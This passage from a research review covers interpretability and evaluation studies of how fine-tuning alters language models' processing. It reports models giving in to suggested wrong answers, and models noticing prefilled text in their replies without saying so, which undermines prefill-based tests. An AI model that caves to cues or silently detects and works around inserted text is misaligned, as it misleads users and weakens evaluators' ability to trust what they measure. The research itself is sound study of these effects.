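Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 general assistant examples that contained no cues. On questions chosen because an aligned model had given in to the cue, the fine-tuned model picked the cued option 86 to 94 per cent of the time in chat format. A model trained on 939,000 examples did so 80 per cent of the time. The lightly trained model was also wrong more often without a cue, so the 86 to 94 per cent may include ordinary mistakes. Adding eight unrelated dialogue turns to the prompt had part of the same effect without fine-tuning, raising the base model's rate from 22 to 69 per cent.

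Gupta and colleagues compared checkpoints from before and after the final stage of reinforcement learning. They found that in 12 of 13 tests, cues raised the probability of the wrong option more after this stage than before it. The effect grew modestly, for example by 5 percentage points on one set of questions for Tulu-3-8B.

They traced this increase by running each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. Swapping the patterns in six middle layers moved the effect of a suggested answer 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other checkpoint's level, in both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. In Tulu, swapping some random sets of layers at first had an equally large effect, but these sets included the layer with one of the circuit's main heads. Swapping 20 new sets without the circuit's layers had little effect.

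In OLMo-2-7B, Laubrock's changes had reached the positions after the text by roughly the layers that were swapped. This match is suggestive at most, because the two studies compare different training stages and different judgements. But they agree that the late layers alone don't explain the change, and that fine-tuning can redirect information or mechanisms the model already has.

Both also measure the answer a model gives immediately, without reasoning first. When Tulu-3-8B reasoned before answering, caving fell from 84 to 10 per cent on arithmetic problems, but only from 92 to 64 per cent on knowledge questions.

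### Wrappers, and how long they last

Jain, Kirk and colleagues suggested an earlier form of this idea in 2023, that fine-tuning often leaves a model's capabilities in place and adds a thin "wrapper" that changes when the model uses them. If so, a model that has stopped showing a capability should still process relevant text correctly, and a little more training should make it show the capability again.

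Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, tested how long this state lasts. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in several equivalent ways, like synonyms, then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only half of the expansions. The models soon stopped writing the other half. But when given text containing a dropped expansion, they still represented it like its synonyms and used it to predict what came next. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

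The loss of behaviour and the loss of representations depended differently on the learning rate, η. A weight moves about ηt in t steps if successive updates push it in the same direction, but only about η√t if their directions are random, because the updates partly cancel. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time to a change caused by consistent updates and quadruple the time to one caused by noise. The loss of behaviour followed the first pattern and the loss of representations the second. When Luo and colleagues changed the training objective so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already improbable, the representations declined on the same schedule, so continued suppression was not the cause. Holding the weights close to their original values could preserve the representations.

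A small transformer trained on English and French text behaved similarly. When fine-tuned on English alone, it stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that. Up to that point, training on French again restored the language immediately, whereas relearning was much harder later. In code models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, Luo and colleagues saw the same separation only in limited cases.

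On this account, whether fine-tuning is a wrapper depends partly on how long it has run. Laubrock's training experiment was short, with one pass through the data and a LoRA correction, so the account would predict its stable probes at the text positions. But random drift of the weights is unlikely to have produced OLMo 2's new encoding of negated statements, which improved the answers and worked even in the base model's upper layers.

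## How a model's own output affects what it does next

Giving two models the same text removes differences in what they write, but the text may still be one model's own output. A reply written by the base model is on-policy for the base model and off-policy for the fine-tuned one. If models process their own words differently from other writers' words, the measured difference between the two models depends on whose text the researcher picked.

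### Each model is most certain on its own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this interaction through *entropy*, the uncertainty of a next-token distribution:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every possible next token. If two tokens have a probability of 50 per cent each, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. At 90 and 10 per cent it is 0.33, and at 99 and 1 per cent it is 0.06. Entropy depends only on the prediction, not on the token that follows, so a model can have low entropy and still be wrong.

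Earlier work had shown that assistant training lowers entropy, and Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the size of the reduction depends heavily on the context. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text. The two sets of text differ in author, subject and format, so the researchers also ran a more controlled comparison. Five instruction-tuned models with 27 to 72 billion parameters answered the same 20 questions, such as "What causes earthquakes?". Each model read all five sets of answers, placed where its own reply would go. Every model had its lowest average entropy on the answers it had written.

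The base Llama model had nearly the same entropy on these answers whether the tuned model or another model had written them. Fine-tuning had therefore lowered entropy more on the tuned model's own writing than on other assistants' writing, a difference that can only be measured with text from more than one writer.

The advantage of a model's own text was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. It also changed during the training of OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. The base model showed essentially no advantage. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text when the text was in the assistant's turn, but higher entropy when it was in the user's turn or had no chat formatting. DPO extended the advantage to all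 three formats, and reinforcement learning then widened it.

The first two of these methods train on supplied responses, so a model can acquire the effect without training on its own output. It is less clear how much each stage contributes, because each checkpoint read its own answers. Both the writer and the reader therefore changed from one stage to the next, and only the other models' answers stayed the same.

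### Recognition or predictable text

Asvin G. and Lindsey call the effect self-recognition. But a model that is confident while writing will produce text it finds predictable, so low entropy on that text might show only that the text is easy to predict.

The writer whose text gave the lowest entropy was different for each reader, which would not happen if one model's answers were simply easier than the others'. The base model read the same words without showing the gap, which also counts against this explanation. The advantage does not require the models' usual tone either. When all five models wrote and read under instructions to be a pirate or a scientist, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text. The OLMo-3 result after supervised fine-tuning is especially hard to explain by easy text, since the model's answers had relatively high entropy when they were placed outside the assistant's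 turn.

These controls don't rule out the possibility that a model may assign high probability to its own text without representing anything about who wrote it. To test this, a researcher would have to compare the model's own text with other text to which it assigns equally high probability.

### How surprise affects later predictions

The *surprise* of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent. Its entropy is 0.33 nats, and the likely token has a surprise of 0.11 and the unlikely one 2.30. When the model samples at temperature 1, its average surprise equals its entropy. A writer with different preferences may choose the unlikely token more often, which raises the model's average surprise.

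Asvin G. and Lindsey tested what such a token does to the next prediction. They took a fixed context, appended one token from somewhere between the top and the bottom of the model's ranking, and measured the new entropy H′. With S as the surprise of the appended token, the results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The slope a was similar for the base model on web text, the tuned model on web text and the tuned model in a chat. In all three cases, a token that was more surprising than expected made the model less certain about what would follow. The constant β was near zero on web text but strongly negative in the chat, where entropy fell even after a token that was as surprising as expected. All the chat contexts ended where the reply begins, so this extra fall may occur only at the start of a reply.

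Asvin G. and Lindsey also found directions in the activations that track surprise, and steering along them changed the entropy of the model's predictions. Steering along directions that track entropy did almost nothing. This supports a mechanism in which unsurprising input makes a model more certain. Part of this mechanism exists before fine-tuning, since the base model's entropy also fell over the course of a text when it sampled at low temperature. They suggest that fine-tuning may start a cascade in which a more confident model writes less surprising tokens, which then make it more confident. They say that surprise explains only part of the effect and that they don't know how a model distinguishes its own text from other text.

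In another test, the researchers paired open prompts, such as "Think of a food", with specific ones, such as "Describe haggis". They took the first few words of the model's answer to the specific prompt, such as "Haggis is", placed them after each prompt and let the model continue. In all eight pairs, the tuned model's continuation had higher entropy after the open prompt than after the specific one. The base model showed the reverse pattern.

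The tuned model's topic seems to be set before it writes anything. In 50 replies to each open prompt, it wrote about far fewer topics than the base model did. The same inserted words can therefore disturb the tuned model and help the base model. For example, an opening about haggis would usually conflict with the tuned model's topic, but it narrows the base model's wide range of possible foods.

The directions that probes find also depend on whether a model is reading its own output. On web text, the directions for most features related to entropy and surprise were fairly similar in the base and tuned models, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.74. When the tuned model read its own chat replies, its directions all had slightly negative similarities to the base model's. The tuned model's directions differed almost as much between its own replies and another model's replies in the same chats,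 so chat formatting was not the main cause. Comparing the two models only on unrelated text, as the activation difference lens does, would miss much of this change.

### When a model reports or rejects inserted text

Llama-3.1-70B can also say, when asked, whether someone else wrote the beginning of its reply. Asvin G. and Lindsey told the model there was a 50 per cent chance that someone else had and, after it had replied, asked whether this had happened. They then replaced the stored keys and values for the user's prompt with those from the paired prompt, after the reply was complete.

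When the model had received an inserted opening about haggis after the open prompt, replacing the stored states of that prompt with those of the haggis prompt suppressed its report of the insertion. The probability of the verdict "prefilled" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four of five domains, and to 0.16 in the fifth. When the model had answered the open prompt with a topic of its own, the same replacement could make it falsely report an insertion. The verdict apparently depends on comparing the answer with an intention stored at the prompt. Replacing only the part of the states along the entropy and surprise directions had no effect on the verdict, while replacing the rest reproduced the whole effect. So these explicit reports come through a different route from the one by which surprise changes entropy.

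Newer models also react to text inserted into their replies, which affects any experiment that has them continue a supplied reply. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that argued against a model's stable preferences, such as text favouring blockbuster games when the model normally chose indie games. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on where the text stood, and never flagged its own text. It also often returned to its usual preference without reporting the insertion. Across models, flagging the text barely correlated with returning to the usual preference. Differences in style mainly affected whether a model flagged the text, while conflict with its preferences mainly affected whether it returned to them.

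Such a return may not be a sign of recognition, since a strong preference could also produce it. Either way, the model may continue differently than it would have if it had chosen the inserted words itself. A low rate of bad behaviour after an inserted bad opening could mean that the model is well behaved, or only that the opening was unlike anything it writes. When Wang and colleagues only asked models to continue altered conversations, the models almost never mentioned the alteration, so a model that doesn't mention an insertion may still have noticed it.

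### An earlier answer changes a later one

A model can react to text as short as one word. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested 22 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?". He inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to the first question and measured its answer to the second. The two versions of each conversation differ by one token.

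Armstrong calls the resulting change *coupling* and defines it as the log-odds of "Yes" after an inserted "Yes" minus the log-odds of "Yes" after an inserted "No". If the model answers "Yes" to the second question 60 per cent of the time after an inserted "Yes" and 50 per cent of the time after an inserted "No", the coupling is about 0.41. A negative coupling means that the model is less likely to answer "Yes" after an inserted "Yes" than after an inserted "No". This need not be a mistake, since someone who has just called a tomato a fruit may be less willing to call it a vegetable.

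In each model, the inserted answer shifted the activations along a direction that was largely shared across topics. Removing it from the activations across a range of layers left at most 17 per cent of the coupling. To find out how a question responds to this direction, Armstrong added a fixed step along it to the activations at an inserted "No". A question "reads it negatively" if the step makes "Yes" less likely. Only three of the 22 models were base models, and Armstrong compared each with its instruction-tuned version:

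| Model | Questions that read the direction negatively, base | The same, instruction-tuned | Pairs with positive coupling, base | The same, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 49% | 93% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 14% | 74% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 43% | 63% | 44% |

A later release built on the Qwen3-4B base model read the direction negatively for 96 per cent of questions. Only 12 per cent of pairs had positive coupling under a prompt to act as a survey respondent, compared with 81 per cent under an ordinary assistant prompt.

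Both versions of each model receive the same questions and inserted answers, so the altered reading is a fixed-text effect. Each model has its own direction, so fine-tuning may also have changed how the answer shifts the activations. However, the coupling figures also changed, and they don't depend on that direction. The main weakness is that the comparison covers only three pairs of models.

In ordinary use, a model supplies the first answer itself, and fine-tuning may change how often that answer is "Yes". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model calls chess a sport 40 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model 80 per cent. After "Yes", the base model calls chess physically demanding 60 per cent of the time, and after "No" 40 per cent. The fine-tuned model reads the first answer the opposite way, with 40 per cent after "Yes" and 60 per cent after "No". The second answer is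 then "Yes" at these rates:

| | Base model gives the first answer | Fine-tuned model gives the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model gives the second | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuned model gives the second | 0.52 | 0.44 |

The fixed-text effect is +0.04 and the text-mediated effect is +0.08, but the total effect is −0.04 because the interaction between them is −0.16. A researcher who measured only the fixed-text effect or only the text-mediated effect would get the sign of the total wrong.

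### Mistakes that lead to further mistakes

A wrong early answer can also lead a model to make further false claims. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether 9677 is a prime number. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 per cent of the time, and when this first word was wrong, they went on to justify it. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and claimed that it equals 13 × 745. When asked separately whether 9677 is divisible by 13, it correctly answered that it is not.

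ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent of its own false claims when they were presented alone, and GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent. Every claim in this check was false, so a general tendency to answer "No" would also raise these figures. Zhang and colleagues call the pattern *hallucination snowballing*. Asking the models to reason before answering made them much more accurate, but mistakes in the reasoning still led to further mistakes. These experiments don't change the weights, so they show how far one early token can influence a reply but not what fine-tuning adds.

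Similar effects appear in later tests of newer models. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long factual answers by Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model's ratio starts from a much lower rate, since 29 per cent of its claims were unsupported after a supported claim, compared with 74 per cent in the smallest model. Neighbouring claims may also both be unsupported because they concern the same obscure subject. Chakrabarti found the pattern within answers that contained both kinds of claim, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

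*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that, in long tasks made of simple steps, models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the context. Showing them only their most recent turns improved performance. According to a summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect of earlier mistakes did not depend on model size, and letting the models think before each answer removed it. The growth with size in Chakrabarti's results may therefore be specific to long factual answers. Reasoning doesn't always prevent errors, though. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes reasoning models that misstate a fact partway through their reasoning but state it correctly when asked for it alone.

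*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) also compares models before and after fine-tuning. Tsui placed the same mistake either in the model's own unfinished reply or in the user's message, and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. The *blind spot* is the share of its accuracy that a model loses when the mistake is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that is right 60 per cent of the time after the user's mistake and 15 per cent after its own has a blind spot of 75 per cent. The average over 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5 per cent.

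Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples of reasoning, in which wrong steps and corrections are common, reduced its blind spot on three sets of problems from 83, 97 and 89 per cent to 9, 35 and 21 per cent. The inserted mistakes were the same before and after, so the new weights changed how the model continued from identical text. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake could do as much without any training, reducing the blind spot by 89 per cent across the models.

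Tsui's result also illustrates a drawback of using inserted text. When he presented models' own uncorrected mistakes as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. Many of these mistakes may reflect missing knowledge, which the inserted mistakes were designed to exclude. These rates are far below the 67 and 87 per cent in the snowballing study, but the check in that study pointed to the exact false claim, and the questions tended to prompt a hasty first answer.

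### Adding a third writer

All four combinations of writer and reader are needed to detect an interaction, but they don't show what causes it. Suppose that a researcher measures entropy and gets these invented results, in nats:

| | Base model's text | Fine-tuned model's text | Another assistant's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model reads | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuned model reads | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
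| Difference | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

The first two columns give an interaction of −0.3. This could arise because the fine-tuned model responds differently to its own text in particular, or to anything an assistant might write. The third column favours the first explanation, since the other assistant's text produces no extra reduction. If the difference there had also been −0.7, the second explanation would be more likely.

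The comparison of Llama readers has the second and third columns, with four other assistants as writers. It lacks the first column because the base model only read the answers. Adding the base model's own answers would show how the recognition effect contributes to the total change from fine-tuning. Using several outside writers also helps, since a single one may resemble one of the two models.

The third writer's text should match the others in topic, length and format. In one test by Wang and colleagues, the evaluation software had added hidden formatting tags to one model's messages, and removing them changed how often models denied writing those messages. The sampling temperature should match too, because text sampled at a low temperature contains fewer surprising tokens, which alone can lower a reader's entropy.
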